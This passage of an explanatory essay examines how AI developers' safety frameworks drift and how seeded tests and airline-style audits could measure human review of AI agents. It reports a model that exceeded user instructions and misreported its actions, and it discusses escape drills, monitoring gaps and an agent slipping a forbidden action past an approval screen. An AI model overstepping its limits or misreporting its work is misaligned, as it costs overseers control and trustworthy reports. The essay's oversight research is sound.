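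Some revisions strengthen the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Other revisions weaken them. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, but since the July revision it promises only to show them to at least 200 employees. The company says it is growing and some of the material is highly sensitive. Security may justify the change, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out an important danger.

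In the same revision, Anthropic redefined the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. A model will not cross it if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that other factors could keep offsetting AI's contribution, so progress need not accelerate. It also says the threshold has been hard to define, and this was its second attempt to clarify it in 2026.

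### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute over what the High rating required in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require these safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

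OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", meaning it could work independently for long periods. The company called its wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

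Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The commentary on the 2025 revision partly supports him, since its author also named cybersecurity as the category that triggered safeguards against misbehaving models. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks independently. It argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

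That last criticism is the strongest. OpenAI may be right about what the drafters meant, but it explained the limit in the same document that announced the first model the limit applied to. A company in that position has an interest in the lenient reading. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by publishing its interpretation months earlier or by asking an independent person to decide. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, so it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law.

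The case is weak evidence of drift because it concerns one release and a contested reading of the rule. A series of releases in which OpenAI always resolved doubts in its own favor would be much stronger evidence.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's safety test results. The model was due in October in ChatGPT and the company's coding product, and could handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Ray's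 *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

Researchers inside OpenAI raised concerns about a new model, and the company abandoned the valuable product weeks before its launch, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). NASA's managers faced a similar choice the night before Challenger flew and chose to launch. OpenAI's decision counts against the more sweeping claims about AI companies. The mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues describe would have kept the worrying results from reaching the people in charge, or led those people to overrule them because of the schedule.

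In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an earlier Astra model had Critical cybersecurity capability, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). For that model, OpenAI describes a behavioral evaluation that could block even internal use. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed.

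All of this happened within about ten weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and, according to Snook's theory, likely to be at its strictest. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can stop a release, but little evidence of what it will do after two years without an incident.

The decision also does not show that OpenAI was following its published framework. Acting beyond instructions and misreporting the result do not clearly fall under any of the three kinds of capability that the April 2025 framework tracks. OpenAI may have applied a stricter internal standard, which would be reassuring, but a company can relax an unpublished standard without telling anyone.

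### What the law now requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of this voluntary system into legal duties. The main duties apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and must not mislead the public about whether they have done so. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

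The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If employees who assess or manage these risks report a serious danger or a violation, the law protects them from retaliation. Large companies must give these employees an anonymous internal channel to report through. The attorney general can seek penalties, which Nolan reports could reach millions of dollars.

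Before SB 53 took effect, Coggins and colleagues complained that a framework is only a PDF file. The law weakens that complaint, but each company still chooses what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's demands as a low floor: a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. A company can legally withdraw an inconvenient promise, but it must do so publicly and give a reason. Those reasons will give Barkett and colleagues the material they need for their test.

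The law may not cover everything in the better-known frameworks. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says that it handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI. This document applies only the parts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that the company considers relevant. If a company commits to less in its legal document than in its voluntary one, it could break a well-known commitment without breaking any that a court would enforce.

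OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further. Fortune quotes an expert who thought a stricter law might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Such a law could both improve safety and benefit OpenAI, and a rule that binds every company would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone.

### What an outsider could detect

Outsiders can easily detect breaches of some kinds of promise but not others. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, so anyone can see if one is late. The Midas Project could bring its complaint because OpenAI had published both the model's High rating and an account of its safeguards.

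Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder to check, as with Anthropic's late tests. Outsiders also cannot tell whether staff tried hard to find a dangerous ability, or whether a manager pressed them to interpret a doubtful result generously. When a company uses a model internally before announcing it, the public may not even know there is anything to check.

Outsiders depend on people with inside access to learn whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic says it will commission a review about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy, but not whether its judgments were sound. It requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. Employees can report violations anonymously. Anthropic must tell its board about any confirmed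 breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public.

The wording of a promise also affects how easy it is to break. Anthropic's early policy contained deadlines, numerical margins and lists of controls. An auditor could check these, but they soon became outdated. The later versions mostly require a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets the company respond to unforeseen dangers and may produce better decisions, but Anthropic warns that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A breach is also harder to prove than a missed deadline was, because a reviewer can usually only disagree with the company's view that its argument is strong.

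## How to measure the gap between written and actual practice

Outsiders can seldom tell whether an AI company follows its own rules, but people inside an organization can find out by observing routine work. Airlines have done this since the 1990s. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit of a scheduled flight and records what the crew does, whether or not anything goes wrong.

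### Watching ordinary flights

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used what they learned in a new teamwork course in daily flying. Training sessions and formal check flights showed what pilots could do when someone was grading them, which may differ from what they usually did. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes how observers from Delta and the University of Texas watched more than 450 flights within three months. Two years later, Continental Airlines and the Texas researchers ran the first audit that also recorded threats and errors. Threats are difficulties the crew must handle, such as bad weather or a malfunction. Errors are departures from what the crew intended or what the airline expected, and observers mark those that look deliberate as "intentional noncompliance".

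The method relies on crews believing that nobody will punish them. Observers do not record names, flight numbers or dates, and any crew can refuse an observer. Managers and the pilots' union sign an agreement that the airline will not use the results to discipline pilots, and most of the observers are working pilots from the same airline. Afterwards, a group from several departments compares the recorded errors with the written procedures. If an observer recorded an error because a pilot omitted a callout that no procedure requires, the group corrects the record.

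James Klinect, who helped develop the method, now runs a company that conducts these audits. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that the company's archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines, and that 49 percent of the flights included at least one deliberate departure from procedure. Crews commonly skipped altitude callouts or ran checklists from memory. Dekker said investigators usually lack this figure for ordinary flights.

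The archive also gives some reason to worry about these departures. Crews made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors on flights with no deliberate departure, 3.9 on flights with one, and 7.5 on flights with two or more. Harder flights probably do not explain the difference, because all three groups faced about the same number of threats. But a tired or careless crew might be more prone to both departures and unintentional errors, and an observer who notices one may look harder for the other. The figures therefore do not show that stricter compliance would prevent the unintentional errors.

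A more recent audit found less danger. *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (Cord and Powell, 2024) analyzes 700 observations from 2019 to 2023 at Air Mobility Command, the US Air Force's transport arm. Crews deliberately departed from procedure on 40 percent of flights, but mismanaged such an error, for example by leaving it uncorrected, on only 10 percent. The command responded by simplifying checklists and changing procedures. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) gives the reasoning for such changes: if 5 percent of crews get a callout wrong, the problem may be those crews, but if 50 percent do, it is probably the callout.

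The main weakness of LOSA is that people behave differently when someone is watching. The FAA warns of "angel" performance by pilots who think management is spying on them. The safeguards seem to work at least partly, since some crews discussed breaking a procedure in front of the observer. Even so, the true rate of departures may exceed the recorded rate. Observers also have to guess at intentions. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times, the observer records one deliberate departure, although the crew may have forgotten. Klinect acknowledges that this is imperfect.

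A repeat audit can show whether a remedy worked. Continental found 70 percent fewer approaches that broke its stability rules in 2000 than in 1996, after training every pilot in managing errors. The figure comes from a Continental manager and there was no comparison airline, so other changes may have contributed. The FAA recommends repeating an audit every three years and waiting at least a year after a major accident, because crews will be unusually careful until then. Three years is too long for a team whose coding agent's default settings can change overnight. Such a team would learn more from a few days of observation every quarter.

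### Confidential reports of near misses

Many airlines let pilots report their own mistakes and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) through the voluntary Aviation Safety Action Program. According to the FAA, these reports help explain why something happened from the crew's point of view, while a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) gives a neutral observer's account of the whole flight. Airlines can use each source to guide the other. For example, if pilots report trouble with departures from one airport, the airline can send more observers there.

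Reports are a poor way to count departures from procedure, because somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* page says that people use voluntary reporting after an adverse event, but practical drift may produce no such event for years. The radar crews over Iraq never brought up the helicopters' wrong code, and a clerk who no longer opens the claim forms sees nothing unusual to report. A rise in reports is also hard to interpret, since work may have become more dangerous or people may have started to trust the reporting system.

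A useful report from a team that uses AI agents might read, "I approved a command, then realized it would have deleted customer records." The log would show an ordinary approval, and only the person who gave it could explain what they had misunderstood. The company should keep such reports out of performance reviews and send them to every team that relies on the same check, because a warning that reaches only one team may do little good, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

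### Why people miss rare dangers

Observers and reports cannot easily show how many dangers a reviewer misses, because real dangers are rare. People are also worse at finding things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this with artificial images of baggage in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). According to Chen and Howe's summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1 percent of the images contained a target as when 50 percent did.

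Later research found a similar pattern in a game whose players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see.

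One explanation is haste. People who almost never find anything get used to answering "nothing there" and sometimes do so before they have finished looking. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people could often correct these misses if they had the chance. Chen and Howe note, however, that this did not help in more difficult searches. An "undo" button on a permission prompt might therefore help a developer who clicked too fast, but it would do little for one who read the command and did not see the danger.

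All of this research concerns objects in pictures. A dangerous command has no fixed appearance, and whether it is dangerous may depend on what the user asked for. The effect probably carries over to some extent, because a developer who has approved hundreds of harmless requests also has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

### Artificial threats in airport baggage

Because real threats are rare, airports also test security officers with fake ones. X-ray machines insert prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of roughly 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. When an officer flags a suspicious item, the machine immediately reveals whether it was artificial. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it. This is a seeded test, which uses harmless planted items to estimate how often reviewers catch real ones.

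Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether the resulting scores reflect officers' ability to detect real threats. They used four years of data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 officers. Officers with better scores were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. An earlier study by other researchers found a modest link of this kind in one dataset and none in another.

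A score needs many planted items before it says much about one person. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, which is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 items per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a low score has consequences for the person. Reliability grows with the number of items according to a standard formula:

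r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. An airport whose 100-item test has a reliability of 0.7 would need about 170 items to reach 0.8 and nearly 390 to reach 0.9. Few companies could show each developer that many planted dangerous commands, so they should use seeded tests to judge the check as a whole rather than individual people.

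The planted items must also look real, because an officer who learns to recognize the fakes could score well and still miss a real bomb. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports a study in which 51 officers rated 600 artificial threat images from their own airport. Of these images, 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those projected onto bags.

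Planted items may improve attention as well as measure it, but the evidence is mixed. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searching for a letter T among Ls missed fewer rare targets when the researchers planted extra targets among the displays. When the students had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter that was planted more often. If the same is true of commands, a company that plants only file deletions may make its developers better at spotting deletions but not leaked passwords.

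Chen and Howe compared planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read every mammogram. Their volunteers looked for simulated tumours, and planting raised the share of displays containing a target from 4 to 44 percent. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planting led people to catch more real targets but also raise more false alarms, and their ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same. Planting may therefore just make people more willing to report a suspected target. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, but the results are a good reason to count false alarms in any test with planted items.

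### Seeded tests of people who check AI

Planted errors can reveal how much people rely on an AI's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

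The AI was simulated and nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so these percentages are not reliable estimates of error rates in hospitals. The experiment is still strong evidence that a wrong suggestion can lead a qualified person to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have got it right. More experienced participants did better, but even the most senior group was wrong more than half the time. An employer that relies on a senior person's signature should therefore test that person's review too.

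The design of the approval screen matters as well. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, sometimes in a way that was not visible in the request itself. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the agent built the file from raw invoices after the user had said to send only totals.

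People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0 percent of the forbidden requests. A full log of the agent's earlier steps reduced this to 32.5 percent. A screen that organized the same facts around the consequence of the action reduced it to 24.2 percent, though the difference between the log and the screen could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7 percent with the ordinary prompt to 85.8 percent with that screen. Half of the requests were forbidden, so the volunteers had far more reason to stay alert than a developer does at work. Research on rare targets suggests that the developer would miss a larger share of them.

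### Why approval rates say so little

A company's approval rate is a poor substitute for planted tests because, when dangerous requests are rare, the rate barely changes even if reviewers miss most of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves the other 990, for an approval rate of 99.0 percent. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and refuses nothing else will stop only one or two of the 10 and approve about 99.9 percent of all requests.

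Ordinary disagreements can easily hide a difference this small. If the second reviewer also refuses ten harmless requests because she prefers another way of doing the task, her approval rate falls to 98.9 percent, which makes her look stricter than the perfect reviewer.

A seeded test measures the catch rate directly, but it needs enough planted items. Suppose a company wants to know whether people catch fewer dangers late in a session than early, and expects rates of about 17 and 5 percent. A standard formula gives the number of planted items, n, that it needs in each group:

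n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two expected catch rates are p₁ = 0.17 and p₂ = 0.05, and p̄ is their average, 0.11. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the two rates are the same. The value 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The top of the fraction comes to about 1.52 and the bottom to 0.0144, so the company needs about 106 planted items early in sessions and 106 late.

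Buser's airport aimed to show artificial threats at a rate of 2.9 percent. At that rate, a team would need to spread 212 planted items among about 7,300 requests. A large company might see that many requests in a day, but a team of five might need months. Bigger differences take fewer items to detect, and a team needs only 32 per group to tell a catch rate of 90 percent from one of 60 percent.

The formula also assumes that every answer is independent. If the same five people answer all 212 planted requests, the results depend heavily on those five, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. Hossain and colleagues adjusted their analysis for this because each volunteer had made 12 decisions. A company can reduce the problem by spreading the planted requests across as many people as possible.

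### Early signs and what else could explain them

Between tests, a team can watch for signs that already exist in its logs and habits. All of them have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it can show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time falls | People have stopped reading closely | Simpler requests, a clearer screen or more skill |
| Standing permissions accumulate | The agent can do more than the written policy allows | The permissions are narrow, or the agent works in a sandbox |
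| Exceptions never expire | A temporary departure has become the usual practice | The rule was wrong and nobody has updated it |
| More sessions bypass the prompts | People are avoiding the check | The team has moved risky work into a sandbox |
| Approval comments are identical | People approve by reflex | A template or a tool writes the comment |
| Staff repeatedly close the same alert without action | A warning has come to seem normal | The alert is badly designed and nearly always false |
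| Newcomers learn the shortcut first | The departure has become ordinary in the group | The written rule is out of date and managers have approved the shortcut |

Review time is easy to measure, but a shorter review isn't always a worse one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the ordinary prompt took a median of 16 seconds and made the most mistakes. But those who saw the consequence screen took 33 seconds, compared with 39 for those who saw the full log, and approved no more forbidden requests. A falling average is therefore worrying only if the requests and the screen have stayed the same. Times too short for anyone to have read the material, such as eight seconds for 400 lines of code, are much stronger evidence of a problem.

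Settings are more reliable than times because they record what the agent may do without asking. Based on Anthropic's figures, very broad permissions appear to be common, so a company should expect to find some. Software makers can also make the problem worse by building tools that learn from past approvals and stop asking about similar actions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Such a tool could permanently allow actions because a tired developer had approved similar ones.

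The best way to tell whether a departure from the written procedure has become normal is to look at what newcomers learn. A manager can ask someone in their second month to demonstrate the check, then ask who taught them to do it that way. If three people from different desks describe the same shortcut and think it is the official procedure, the team has almost certainly drifted. This exercise takes an hour and provides information that cannot be found in logs.

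Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an end date, so anyone can count how many remain in place after the reason no longer applies. The useful number for alerts is how often someone investigated before closing one. A hundred closures within seconds suggest that people have stopped looking, but if someone investigated each time, the alert itself is probably poor.

A seeded test can often clarify what an ambiguous sign means. If review times have halved but reviewers still catch as many planted dangers as before, they have probably become more skilled.

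### What researchers have tested on people who work with AI

The evidence for planted dangers is the most direct. Anthropic's testers, Yan's participants and the volunteers in Hossain's study all judged requests from AI agents, and Dratsch's radiologists believed they were judging an AI system's advice. But all of them were doing tasks that researchers had set up, not their ordinary jobs.

Log comparisons, such as the code-review studies by He, Gao, Yu and their colleagues, use records of real work, but these records do not show how many faults the reviewers missed.

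Observation without penalties, confidential reporting and years of continuous seeded testing come from aviation. There appears to be no published airline-style audit of a team that supervises AI agents. Some parts of the method should carry over easily, such as promising not to punish people and comparing each recorded error with the written rule. Live observation may not carry over as easily. Two pilots have to talk to each other, so an observer can hear them agree to skip a checklist. But a developer approves requests alone and in silence, and asking her to explain each click aloud would probably make her more careful than usual. Recording her screen with her consent and watching the recording with her afterwards might affect her behavior less.

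### A procedure for a company that uses AI

An online shop might have a written rule that a person must read every command before an AI agent runs it on the live customer database. The shop could check in six steps whether people follow this rule.

1. Choose one critical rule and say what following it looks like. Here the developer must open the full command, see which records it affects and decide whether the task requires it. A rule that says only "review carefully" is too vague to measure.
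2. Observe ordinary work without blame. Colleagues from another team sit with developers who agree to it and record no names. They note what people look at before approving and what they skip. As in a cockpit, they interrupt only if they see serious and immediate danger.
3. Compare the observations with the logs. The shop counts all the agent's commands on the database, including those for which no prompt appeared because a standing permission covered them.
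4. Plant harmless requests that look dangerous. The shop copies them from real mistakes by agents and changes only the text on the screen, so an approval runs nothing harmful. It tells staff that such tests will happen, but not when, and reveals each one as soon as the person has answered. It also counts how often people refuse legitimate requests.
5. Ask people why they depart from the rule. "What made this hard last Thursday?" will usually get a more honest answer than "Do you follow the procedure?" Salerno and colleagues found that trust, time pressure and the importance of the task all affect how closely people look, and each of these calls for a different remedy.
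6. Fix the rule, the tool or the practice, then measure again. If most of the commands only read data, the shop can openly exempt them. If the prompt hides which records will change, it needs a better prompt. If the rule is sound and the screen is clear, developers may need more time or closer supervision.

Steps 3 and 4 are most useful together. Suppose a prompt appeared for 2,600 (65 percent) of the 4,000 commands the agent ran on the database last quarter, and developers caught 24 of 40 planted dangers, or 60 percent. If dangerous commands are equally common with and without a prompt, the check would stop 60 percent of 65 percent of them, which is 39 percent. The manual implies that it stops nearly all. With only 40 planted items, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 74 percent, but even at 74 percent the check would stop fewer than half of the dangerous commands.

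Paying closer attention could raise the total to 65 percent at most, because 1,400 commands never reached a person. The shop should therefore start by finding out who created the standing permissions and which ones it still needs.

### A procedure for an AI laboratory

A laboratory can follow the same steps, but the events that matter most to it are rarer and involve more teams. It might choose the rule that staff stop a test if the model reaches a system outside its permitted environment, and restart the test only after a named person has seen all earlier alerts about that model.

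Observers would sit with on-call staff during ordinary shifts, including nights and the weeks before a release, when the pressure to continue is greatest. Some observers should come from outside the laboratory. The FAA suggests that 10 to 20 percent of an airline's observers be outsiders, because they notice problems that the airline's own staff no longer see.

The laboratory can compare the log of tests run on its computers with the log of tests its monitors covered. Any test that appears only in the first log ran without monitoring, regardless of the written policy. The laboratory can also compare the time of each restart with the time of its approval. An approval dated an hour after the restart means that someone completed the form after other people had already made the decision.

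For a seeded test, the laboratory could replay the records of a past escape as if it were happening now. It should keep the exercise away from real outside systems and have someone ready to call it off. A harder version would send one part of the evidence to the security staff and another to the researchers who study the model's behavior. Neither part would look serious alone, so the exercise would test whether anyone puts them together. Structural secrecy produces failures to connect evidence in this way, and a test of one person's attention cannot detect them.

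A laboratory could never run 106 such exercises, but a few can be informative if they go badly. If staff stopped 95 percent of dangerous tests, they would fail three or more exercises in a set of five only about once in 900 sets. Three failures would therefore be strong evidence that the procedure does not work as claimed. Five successes would prove much less, because staff who stop only 55 percent of dangerous tests would have a 5 percent chance of passing all five.

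Someone without responsibility for the release date should interview people at the laboratory about why they let a test continue, and the results should go to the board or an outside reviewer. Otherwise the executives who set the deadlines would decide whether the deadlines were the problem.

### Surveillance, gaming and tests that become rituals

The most obvious drawback of measurement is that people dislike being watched. Uber's managers chose not to watch its test drivers live for this reason, and they seldom reviewed the recordings. Software makes the problem worse because an agent's log already contains every developer's name and the time of every click. A company that promises anonymous observation breaks that promise if it keeps a ranked list of its fastest approvers. It can remove names before anyone analyzes the data, publish results only for whole teams, and agree in writing with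 staff on what it will never use the data for. Klinect and colleagues treat a high number of refusals by crews as a sign of lost trust and a reason to suspend the audit at once.

A drawback of anonymity is that a team average may hide one developer who approves everything without reading it, and the company will have given up the right to find out who it is. This is usually acceptable for a check that many people perform, because a departure common enough to matter will show up in the average. It may not be acceptable for a job in which one person's inattention can kill someone, such as supervising a self-driving car.

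People who face consequences for a score will try to improve the score. Buser and colleagues mention that some airports reward or penalize officers for how well they detect artificial threats, and that European rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. This gives officers a reason to learn what the artificial threats look like. Developers could similarly refuse anything unusual, which would catch every planted command but slow the work badly. If the company sets a minimum review time, developers can leave the window open while they do something else.

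Managers can also inflate the catch rate by planting dangers that anyone would notice. Buser and colleagues found that the airport scores were reliable only when the images were hard enough for officers to miss more than a tenth of them. Someone whose performance is not judged by the result should therefore choose the planted items and make some of them difficult.

Even an honest seeded test can lose its value through repetition. If the same five commands appear every quarter, colleagues will tell one another about them and learn to recognize the test instead of the danger. Buser's airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year. A software team should probably replace its planted commands much faster, because agents and their typical mistakes change within months. It should also keep running the tests, because if planted dangers help people stay alert, the catch rate will fall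 when the tests stop.

Audits can also become a ritual. Werfelman reports that Klinect told an international air safety summit in 2013 that many airlines pass LOSA results to departments that are "always fighting the latest crisis" and have little time for problems that have not yet caused one. He recommended that a separate review board, made up mainly of ordinary pilots, turn the findings into proposals for management. A company can check its own audits by listing what each of the last three changed. The audits have become a ritual if they changed nothing while departures from the rule continued.
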